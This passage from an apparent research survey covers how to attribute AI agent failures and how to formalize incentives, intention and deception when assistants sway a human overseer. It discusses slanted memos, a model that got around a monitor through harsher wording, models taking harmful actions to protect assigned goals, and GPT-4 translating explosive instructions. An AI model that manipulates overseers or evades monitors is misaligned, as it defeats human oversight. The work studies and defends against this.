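Choosing again at step k also means choosing again at every later step. An early step that did nothing wrong can therefore appear to matter, because choosing again there gives the agent another chance at the later step where it went wrong. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. After this "point of commitment", choosing again no longer saves the run. In one example, a hidden instruction in a customer's message leads a support agent to pay a refund. The program selects the step at which the agent decided to pay, not the tool call that carried out the decision.

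The program estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. It keeps different groups of steps at their original actions, replays the rest, and averages how much each step adds to the probability of failure.

Shah checked both methods on synthetic models with known answers. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the first method found that step. In a model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, the Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. The three values added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

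Neither test contains an overdetermined or preempted failure, but we can work out what the program should return. Shah's exact total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when replayed. The table uses this figure to compare Shah's model with one in which either error alone is enough to cause the failure. Both steps went wrong in the original run.

| Failure requires | Effect of replaying from step 1 | Effect of replaying from step 2 | Step selected | Exact Shapley values |
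|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 0.91 | 0.70 | Step 2 | 0.455 each |
| Either error | 0.49 | 0 | Step 1 | 0.245 each |

The point-of-commitment rule thus assigns blame to the last agent when both errors were needed and to the first when either was enough. The Shapley values are equal for the two agents in both cases, which seems better. But in the preempted version of the approval case, with the two memos as the steps and the overseer as part of the environment, they give B half the blame even though nobody read B's memo. The overseer reads B's memo whenever A's is missing, so the numbers are the same as in the second row. The point-of-commitment rule selects whichever assistant wrote first, even if the overseer read the other one's memo.

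In the plain version, replaying a step shows what the agent would probably do if it tried again, not what would have happened if it had acted well. An assistant that slants every memo will slant the new one too, so the outcome never changes and the program finds no cause. Shah's program also lets the user force a particular action, which avoids this problem, but its attribution methods don't use that option. Replay is also limited to tools that are safe to run many times, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools.

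### Effects that pass through other agents

One agent's action often matters mainly because of how other agents respond to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) separates this part of an action's effect from the rest. In its main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

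This total effect of 0.82 has two parts:

- The total agent-specific effect is what happens if the patient still gets the original treatment at step 10, but from then on the clinician and the AI both act as they would have after the change. This raises the probability of success by about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total.
- The other part starts from the run with vasopressors and asks what would be lost if the patient had got the original treatment at step 10 while everyone's later actions stayed the same. The loss is about 0.446, or 54.4% of the total.

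Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the two parts add up to the total effect. They use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, and divide the second among the patient's successive states. The calculation needs an assumption about how chance enters the model, because different models can fit the same data but give different results for what would have happened.

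The method explains a total effect, so it has little to explain when a backup reduces that effect to zero. One example is early preemption, with the overseer's response treated as part of the environment. If A had stayed silent, B would have stepped in and the overseer would still have approved. The total effect is therefore 0, and so are both of its parts.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a state-specific effect, which changes A's action while keeping all later agents' actions as they actually were. In early preemption, B then stays silent, and the probability of approval falls from 1 to 0. The Halpern–Pearl witness holds B's silence fixed in the same way, and this identifies A's memo as a cause. But the decomposition doesn't include the state-specific effect, because it and the agent-specific effect don't always add up to the total. The state-specific effect also fails under overdetermination,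 because B's memo stays in place.

### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

In the failures discussed so far, an agent did something wrong and left a trace in the log. Teams can also fail because no agent did something that a single agent working alone would have done. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies why this happens, following earlier work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*.

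In one task, agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both goals is impossible, so the agents must choose which one to sacrifice. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

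A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did all three less often. Averaged over the five models, single agents led by 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only 4 after the researchers controlled for these behaviors. Statistically, the behaviors account for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this share is not a causal estimate, because they assigned teams and single agents at random but only observed the behaviors. On the news task, the share was 16% and not statistically significant.

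Searching for a decisive error does not help much here. If any of the nine agents could have tested and repaired the program, each one's failure to do so is a but-for cause of the missed cases. But a log does not record a test that nobody ran. One could count every step as an error because the agent did not run the test at that step, but then the earliest step is the decisive one, and the manager gets all the blame because it acted first.

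Naumov and Tao use "diffusion of responsibility" for outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. Srinivasan and colleagues use it for a change in behavior, where an agent in a team allows a harm that it would have stopped when working alone. Their most reliable remedy made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, let that coder change anyone's code, and had the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not eliminate the difference between agents in teams and agents working alone. The study tested only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

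### How people assign causation

Courts and regulators will also rely on human judgment. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses. They also rated each party's blame, how foreseeable the outcome was to that party, and how likely the outcome would have been without it.

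| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 82 | 62 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer skipped adequate tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

In the first three stories, the differences between user and AI were 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58 standard deviations, which are moderate effects. Letting the AI choose the means changed the ratings a great deal, but letting it also choose the goal hardly changed them. In the last story, the gap between user and developer was 1.53 standard deviations. The user's rating fell from 51 to 38 when the developer was added, although in this version the user also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly.

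Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI made the request and a human did the hacking. People rated a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. When the hacker chose the means, they rated a human hacker 93 and an AI hacker 80, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

These ratings don't simply follow the but-for test. When the user ordered the hack and the developer had ignored test results, participants put the chance that the losses would still have happened at 59 out of 100 without the user, 24 without the AI and 29 without the developer. They still gave the user the highest causal rating. Perhaps they thought somebody else would have misused such a system, which would make this a kind of preemption. But none of the stories includes an explicit backup or two sufficient causes, so the experiments don't test this.

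People's judgments of the user also depend on how a story describes the AI. When the AI chose the means, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25 if the story presented the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, even though the user did the same thing. Carro and Lagnado compare this with earlier findings that people hold each agent less responsible when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, but here the hack needed both parts. The drop looks more like the effect of adding variables to a causal model.

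When people blame an AI, legal rules may force them to move that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidental harms among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI. This could cost victims their compensation, since under some American rules a victim who bears half the fault receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount owed from either one.

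## Incentives and intentions to influence an overseer

Failure attribution starts after something has gone wrong, but a developer would rather know beforehand whether an assistant's objective rewards it for influencing the overseer. A rule may also need to treat an assistant that set out to mislead the overseer differently from one that did so by accident. Researchers have formally defined incentives for the first purpose and intentions for the second. An incentive depends on the agent's objective and environment, while an intention depends on the agent's reasons for acting. Both definitions depend on what would change if the agent acted differently, so backups are a problem for them too.

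### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximize, and the remaining nodes represent everything else. An arrow from a node into a decision node means the agent observes that node's value before it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict what a system will learn to do if training successfully optimizes its objective.

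The diagram shows only which variables affect which. Calculations also require probabilities for the background variables and equations for all the nodes except the decision. The agent's policy supplies the decision's equation, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

For the preempted version of the approval case, we can make A the decision and keep the equations R_A = A, R_B = B ∧ ¬R_A and O = R_A ∨ R_B. We add a utility node with U = O, so assistant A gets 1 if the overseer approves and 0 otherwise. Unless stated otherwise, A cannot see whether B has a memo ready.

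### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its expected utility by way of X. Let s be what the agent observes before deciding. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π, there is some decision d such that:

E_π[U_{X_d} | s] ≠ E_π[U | s]

The right side is the agent's expected utility under π. On the left, the agent still follows π, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d, so U can change only through X. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) wanted to improve on an earlier definition, under which an agent had an incentive to change anything it would change if it could. By that definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though the program had no way to do so.

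Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps by provoking strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. It has no incentive to influence the opinions the user held at the start, because it cannot change them. Everitt and colleagues likewise describe the concern that an advanced AI system would manipulate its overseer for reward as an incentive to influence the overseer's behavior.

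Now suppose B will certainly have a memo ready. The overseer then gives approval no matter what A does, so O_d is 1 for every decision d, and both sides of the formula equal 1. A has no instrumental control incentive on the approval. It has none on R_A either, because if the overseer did not read A's memo, B's memo would get the approval instead.

A may still send a slanted memo instead of staying silent, because every policy is optimal when the utility is always 1. Training on this objective would give A no reason to start or stop slanting its memos.

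If B is ready with probability 0.9, the incentive reappears. Sending the memo guarantees approval, while staying silent leads to approval with probability 0.9, so A's only optimal policy is to send. When O takes the value it would have had if A had stayed silent, expected utility falls from 1 to 0.9. The two sides of the formula therefore differ, and A has an incentive on the approval. The same would be true if B were ready with probability 0.999999, because the definition accepts a difference of any size. If A could see whether B was ready, it would have the incentive only when B was not ready.

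Suppose B is certain to be ready and sending a memo slightly reduces A's utility. A's best policy is then to stay silent and let B persuade the overseer. If R_B instead took the value it has when A sends a memo, the overseer would read neither memo and would refuse approval. A therefore has an incentive on the overseer's reading of B's memo, but still none on the approval.

### Why the graph is more cautious than the formula

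A diagram's arrows are enough to identify possible incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision "admits" an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations and probabilities with these arrows produces the incentive.

In the approval case, the path runs from A through R_A and O to U, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence the approval even if B is certain to be ready.

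I think a developer should generally prefer this more cautious check. The arrows often follow from the system's design, but the probability that another company's assistant has a memo ready may be unknown. That probability can also change. If someone switches B off, A acquires an incentive to influence the overseer even though nothing about A has changed. A developer who relied on the formula would have to redo the calculation, whereas one who used the graph would have seen the possibility from the start.

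The graph also gives more false alarms. The path is the same if A writes only honest memos, so the graph does not distinguish informing the overseer from misleading them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show which incentives are stronger. Removing the path, as path-specific objectives try to do, may remove useful influence as well as harmful influence.

Neither the formula nor the path covers side effects. Suppose A's objective rewards long memos regardless of the overseer's decision, but long memos also happen to persuade the overseer. No path leads from O to U, so A has no instrumental control incentive on the overseer's decision. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an impact incentive for such cases, which exists if every optimal policy makes a variable differ from its value under some baseline policy by more than a chosen amount.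 A diagram admits this incentive if the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the agent's decision, even if the variable does not affect utility.

Backups also affect impact incentives. If the baseline is silence and B is certain to be ready, the overseer approves even under the baseline, so A has no impact incentive on the approval. A does have an impact incentive on R_A, because the overseer reads A's memo only if A sends one. A developer would find this incentive only if the model included which memo the overseer reads.

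### Intention as a reason for acting

An incentive concerns all optimal policies, but an intention belongs to an agent that may be suboptimal or wrong about the world. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by whether an outcome was the reason for a choice. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would be just as happy not to water them if they were guaranteed to grow anyway.

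The same test separates intended results from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still want to if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will reach it.

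People can also have several reasons for one action, none of which is enough alone, so the definition allows the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes. It must also specify the settings in which the guarantee applies, because an outcome may depend on the agent in some settings and not in others.

Suppose the agent follows policy π in a model of its own beliefs, and the actual setting is e. It intentionally causes the value of O in e if there are an alternative policy π̂, a set of variables Y that includes O, and a group of settings for each variable in Y, with e in the group for O, such that:

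E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}]

W stands for all these groups of settings. The subscript on the right means that each variable in Y, in its chosen settings, takes the value it would have had under π. The inequality means that the alternative would be at least as good as π if these results were guaranteed. Finally, no smaller set of variables or smaller group of settings may satisfy the inequality. Without this requirement, one could add any side effect to Y and call it intended.

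In the preempted version with U = O and a 0.9 chance that B is ready, A's policy of sending has expected utility 1, and the alternative, silence, has expected utility 0.9. To make silence as good as sending, we need only guarantee approval when B is not ready. When B is ready, the overseer would approve anyway, so a guarantee adds nothing and the minimality requirement excludes it.

A therefore intentionally causes the approval only if B was not ready, and the same holds for R_A. In the nine cases out of ten when B has a memo ready, A persuades the overseer with a slanted memo but, by this definition, intends neither the approval nor the reading that led to it. If B is certain to be ready, staying silent is as good for A as sending its memo, even before we guarantee any outcome, so A intends nothing.

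### Intention and actual causation

Ward and colleagues' Theorem 7 states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, by the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. The restriction to the agent's own model matters in a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but not intentionally, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

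Corollary 8 states that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where every policy would lead to it. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that gets utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender does not intend this continued watch time, because the app would have kept running whatever the recommender chose.

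That seems right for the sleeping user, on whom the recommendation had no effect. But the case of the overseer with two memos is different, because A's memo actually persuaded the overseer. The recommendation is more like B's unread memo. The definition treats A's memo and the recommendation alike because it depends only on whether the outcome would have been different without them.

The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition can tell them apart by holding R_B at 0, its actual value. Ward and colleagues instead use the but-for test in their proof, holding nothing fixed. They argue that the outcome must differ under the alternative policy, since otherwise the actual setting would not belong to the smallest group. The proof of Corollary 8 likewise assumes that a decision cannot be an actual cause if changing it alone leaves the outcome the same, though preemption is the standard counterexample to that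 assumption.

The proofs also omit the case where the guarantee covers several variables. In early preemption, B = ¬A and O = A ∨ B. Suppose A wants the approval but dislikes B's involvement, so its utility is U = O − cB, with c between 0 and 1. Sending a memo gives A a utility of 1. The table shows A's utility from staying silent under different guarantees.

| Guaranteed while A stays silent | O | B | A's utility |
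|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 − c |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1 − c |
| B sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval, and B sends nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Silence is as good as sending the memo only if we guarantee both things. The smallest set of variables therefore includes O, and A intentionally causes the approval, even though the overseer approves under every policy. This is a counterexample to Corollary 8. Theorem 7 still holds in this case because A's memo is an actual cause when B's silence is held fixed, but the published proof does not establish that.

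So whether A intends the approval can depend on whether it minds B's involvement. Ward and colleagues test whether an alternative policy would become as good as the chosen one if it gained certain results, which Carey calls additive intent. To avoid the dependence on B's involvement, Carey suggests subtractive intent, which tests whether the chosen policy would become as bad as the alternative if it lost those results. In the example, forcing B to send its memo is enough to lower A's utility from 1 to 1 − c. By the subtractive test, A therefore intends only to keep B out, and B's memo is also the only one of the two variables on which A has an instrumental control incentive.

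### Reasons and prohibitions

One can defend the results for the approval case by saying that intention depends on an agent's reasons for acting. A sent its memo because B might not have been ready. When B was ready, the memo served no purpose A cared about, so the approval then gave A no reason to send it.

The law offers some support for this view. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes its definition of intent from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The last condition makes intention depend on reasons, but the definition doesn't divide the result into settings. A wanted the approval, believed its memo might secure it, and acted because of that belief, so A seems to have intended the approval whether or not B was ready.

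The division into settings makes it awkward to write a rule against intentionally causing approval. An assistant could send the same memo on two days, with the same beliefs and hopes, and break the rule on only one of them, depending on whether a colleague had a second memo ready without the assistant knowing. In the overdetermined version, two assistants could each expect the other to send a slanted memo with probability 0.9. If both send one, the overseer approves because of the two memos, but neither assistant intended the approval.

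A prohibition also has to cover harm that an agent foresees but does not want. Hal Ashton, who proposed requirements for defining intent in algorithms, describes someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths are a side effect, but Ashton counts them as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues set out to define only direct intent. Under their definition, an assistant that wants to finish quickly and knows its shortened memo will mislead the overseer would not intend the overseer's mistake.

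These objections apply mostly to judging single incidents. Before deployment, a developer can check whether there is any possible setting in which A's policy would intentionally cause approval with a slanted memo. If the chance of a backup is 0.9, such a setting exists, and a rule against such policies would also cover the occasions when B was ready. The loophole remains if B is certain to be ready in the model.

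### Intending to affect a variable

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original approach, which Ward and colleagues refined, an agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would become at least as good once the variable was guaranteed to take, in every setting, the value that the agent's actual action would give it. The set of variables fixed in this way must again be minimal. The agent intends to bring about a particular value if it also considers that value possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

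With a 0.9 chance that B is ready, A intends to bring about the approval, and this does not change when B turns out to be ready. Ward and colleagues object that the older definition lets an agent intend outcomes it cannot influence, such as the user falling asleep. But this feature seems to give the better answer in the approval case.

The table compares the definitions when U = O. The diagram admits an incentive on the approval in every row.

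| Situation in which A acts | Instrumental control incentive on O | Intention in Ward and colleagues | Intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preempted or overdetermined, B has a 0.9 chance of being ready | Yes | Only if B was not ready | Yes |
| Preempted or overdetermined, B certain to be ready | No | No | No |
| Early preemption, B certain to step in | No | No | No |
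| Switch between two memos | No | No | No |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black is certain to make him do it if he doesn't choose to. But by their definition, Jones doesn't intend to kill Smith if he cares only about Smith's death. He does intend it if he would also rather poison Smith than shoot him, for the same reason that A's dislike of B's involvement made the approval intended.

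The intentions we attribute to an agent also depend on which alternatives we consider. In one of their examples, an agent saves George and lets Tom and Jim die, because saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. If the only alternative we consider is doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to protect his shoes. To conclude that he also intends to protect his shoes, we have to include the option of saving Tom and Jim, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the moral choice.

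Similarly, suppose A could warn the overseer about the slant in both memos, and the warning would lead to a refusal. Compared with warning the overseer, sending the memo leads to approval in every setting, so A intends the approval under both definitions, no matter how certain the backup is. But by the same comparison, an assistant also intends the approval if it wants it but stays silent and lets B persuade the overseer. Whether that judgment is too harsh depends on whether assistants have a duty to warn.

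The choice of variables can also hide an intention to mislead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley that will stop before it reaches five people if it hits one person on a side track. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the person's death, someone who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. A modeler could similarly draw one arrow from the slanted memo to the approval and another to the overseer's false belief, with no arrow from the belief to the approval. The false belief would then count as a side effect. If the memo actually works by creating the false belief, someone has to notice that the model is wrong.

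### A formal definition of deception

Researchers do not always define deception before they study it. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. Ward and others built one on intention. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it, S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

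1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Here, T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ was true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false.

In Sahbane and colleagues' example, a signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaler. The signaler gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to retreat if it is weak. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak signaler gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. If it were sure not to be attacked, it would get 3 by retreating, so its reason for defending is to prevent the attack. The opponent wrongly acts as though the signaler were strong, and the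 signaler knows it is weak, so all three conditions hold.

Now suppose that assistant A's memo convinces the overseer that an unsafe proposal is safe, and B has a similar memo ready. The overseer has a false belief that A does not share. But A does not intentionally cause the approval in this setting, so condition 1 fails. Under this definition, A has not deceived the overseer, even though the overseer approved the proposal because of A's misleading memo. B has not deceived the overseer either, because nobody read B's memo.

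The definition can also be too broad, because it does not require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose the overseer already thinks the proposal is safe but has forgotten to approve it. A knows the proposal is unsafe and sends a reminder of the deadline that makes no claims about safety. If the overseer then approves, and would not have done so without the reminder, A has deceived the overseer about the proposal's safety under this definition. The reminder did not create or support the false belief, though one might still call this deception by silence.

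Sahbane and colleagues' program for detecting deception goes through every setting and classifies a policy as deceptive if all the conditions hold in at least one. If B has a 0.9 chance of being ready, the program would still classify A's policy as deceptive, because the conditions hold in the setting where B isn't ready. Testing every setting is feasible in their small games, but they expect it to become intractable in larger ones, where the program might have to test a random sample instead. A sample could easily miss the rare setting in which the backup fails.

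### Inferring intentions from behavior

Nobody can read an AI system's beliefs and utility function directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral version of their definition. In this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. As before, the set of guaranteed outcomes must be minimal. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and breaks ties in a particular way.

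They first apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

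Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by editing its prompts. These are demonstrations on an old model, and the paper shows only one exchange for each condition, but they illustrate how the test works:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended to get the user medical attention.
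- Instructed to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but went on hinting if the user said "apple" instead.
- Told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user toward "monkey", which the test classes as an intended means.
- A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated them. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused.

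In the last case, GPT-4's behavior changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named it, just as Louis did not recognize his uncle. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed something besides whether the user's knowledge was guaranteed.

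The corresponding test for an overseer would be to tell an assistant that the proposal already has approval and check whether its next memo is still slanted. An assistant that slants every memo out of habit would still slant this one, so the test would find no intention to win approval, as with the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. The test would also miss an assistant that was already certain of a backup, because it would learn nothing new from the added sentence.

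### Later tests and the need for controls

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They distinguish deception that is a conditioned response from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks another party believes. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, or because it expects its owner to think it needs the toilet. One way to tell which is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly skeptical.

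Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a language model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training data favored certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and another copy of the model used those descriptions in its decision. The first model may have been planning to get around the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues recommend testing such models in closely related scenarios that change the models' beliefs, but warn that a prompt can change those beliefs in unintended ways or lead a model to play a role.

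*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points in a grid-based task and added a single sentence. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. A sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct usually made it switch, including in 62.5% of the cases where the model had given its eventual action a probability of at least 95%.

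A test like the one on GPT-4 therefore needs a baseline. If a slanting assistant changes its memo after reading "the proposal already has approval", the tester should check how often it also does so after reading a neutral sentence of similar length. The tester should also run the original prompt several times, since a model may answer differently each time. Shah's replay program includes this baseline as a "null intervention".

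What counts as a change also matters. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example in which "action 2" means hiding from a bear in one scenario and facing a lion in another. An agent that chooses action 2 both times has behaved differently, so one has to compare what the actions mean. For memos, this means comparing their slant and ignoring mere differences in wording.

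*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a more controlled setup that gives a model a simulated mailbox and eight tools. The messages separately supply a threat to the model's goal, a link between a harmful action and that goal, the fact that makes the action harmful, and the identifiers needed to carry it out. They also offer a harmless action as a control. Because the identifiers appear only in the messages, the model cannot take the harmful action without opening the messages. This reduces the problem in the translation case, where GPT-4 may not have known what it was helping with, though a model can still misunderstand what it reads.

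In one condition, the prompt names the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal, and in another, the model must work this out from the same facts. The models sometimes attempted the harmful action early and then refused, so a test that recorded only the final choice would miss some attempts. To test for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, one could guarantee the goal by removing the threat and see whether the model still takes the harmful action.

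Under Cano Córdoba's method for investigating accidents, such tests can be inconclusive. The method calculates the agent's agency over an outcome and an "intention quotient" for its behavior. If agency is high enough, a high quotient is evidence that the agent acted intentionally and a low one is evidence that it did not. Otherwise, the method generates similar scenarios, averages both measures over them and checks again, and the evidence may still be insufficient. In the approval case, A has very little agency over the approval because the backup is almost certain, so the investigator would presumably have to include scenarios in which B had no memo ready and decide how many to count.

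## Training objectives meant to remove the incentive to manipulate

If an assistant's objective rewards it for persuading the overseer, the developer can change the objective. One option is to penalize the assistant for any difference it makes to the overseer's decision, which gives it a reason to keep the decision as it would otherwise have been. Another is to leave that difference out of the reward, so that the assistant has no reason to push the decision either way.

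### Penalties for influence

A penalty needs something to compare with. Let ā be the assistant's default action, usually silence, and let O_ā be the decision the overseer would have made if the assistant had taken it. If U is the original reward, the new objective is

U − λ · |O − O_ā|

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the plain version of the approval case, A's difference is 1. In the overdetermined and preempted versions, it is 0 for each assistant, but their joint difference is 1 if the default is silence from both.

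This penalty is a numerical version of the but-for test, but the test's blind spot for causes with a backup matters less here than in a rule. Suppose U = O and A thinks there is a 0.9 chance that B has a memo ready. Sending a memo then raises the chance of approval by 0.1 and the expected penalty by 0.1λ. Any λ above 1 makes silence better, because a likely backup reduces the reward for persuasion as much as the penalty. If B is certain to be ready, sending a memo brings A neither a gain nor a penalty.

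The problem arises when A has another reason to send the memo, such as an extra reward of 0.2 for each memo it delivers. If B is ready with probability q, A gains by sending the memo whenever λ is below 1 + 0.2/(1 − q). This threshold is 1.2 without a backup, 3 if q is 0.9, and 21 if q is 0.99. A developer who chose λ by testing one assistant alone might find that it deters none of them when several work together.

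Penalizing each assistant for the joint difference doesn't help if the assistants learn separately. If B sends its memo, the overseer approves and A receives the full penalty whether or not it also sent one. The joint penalty works better if a single training process controls both assistants and can find the policy in which neither sends a memo.

The penalty also applies to influence that the developer wants. An honest memo that persuades the overseer to refuse a dangerous proposal incurs the same penalty as a slanted one that wins approval. The penalty can even give an assistant a reason to undo good decisions. Suppose A's routine status report leads the overseer to look into a sound proposal and decide to approve it. The overseer would have refused if A had stayed silent, so A can now avoid the penalty by persuading the overseer to refuse.

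Alignment researcher Alex Turner describes a related problem with penalties for side effects in general. If the penalty covers everything that would not have happened had the agent done nothing, it also covers what other people do in response to the agent. Turner calls such an agent "clingy", because it has a reason to restrain other people as well as itself. In one of his examples, an agent moves a vase to where a person can break it, and the person decides to do so. Turner's remedy is to ask at each step what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, while other people still acted as if they had seen its actual behavior. The penalty then covers only effects that depend on the agent's own action at that step, which excludes the person's decision to break the vase.

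This remedy excuses too much when applied to an overseer. In the plain version, we would remove A's memo but let the overseer respond as if it had arrived. The overseer approves either way, so A incurs no penalty, even though its memo alone secured the approval. Turner acknowledges that an agent could escape the penalty by getting people to act for it, for example by threatening them, and suspects that designers face a fundamental trade-off. They can hold the agent responsible for what people do, which gives it a reason to limit their freedom, or they can excuse it and assume that nobody can corrupt those people, but a rule against manipulation exists because that assumption may be false.

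### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building models whose overriding goal is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms had earlier tried to write this goal as a formula:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is the person's values. Empowerment is how much more power the person has under π than under π₀. The similarity score, sim, is 1 if the person's values have the same distribution under both policies and approaches 0 as the distributions diverge.

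Harms measures power by how much the world responds to what a person does. In one example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favorite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31, and if they always do, it is about 57. If they read her body language and serve her favorite no matter what she orders, she gets the food she likes most, but her power falls to 0 because her orders make no difference.

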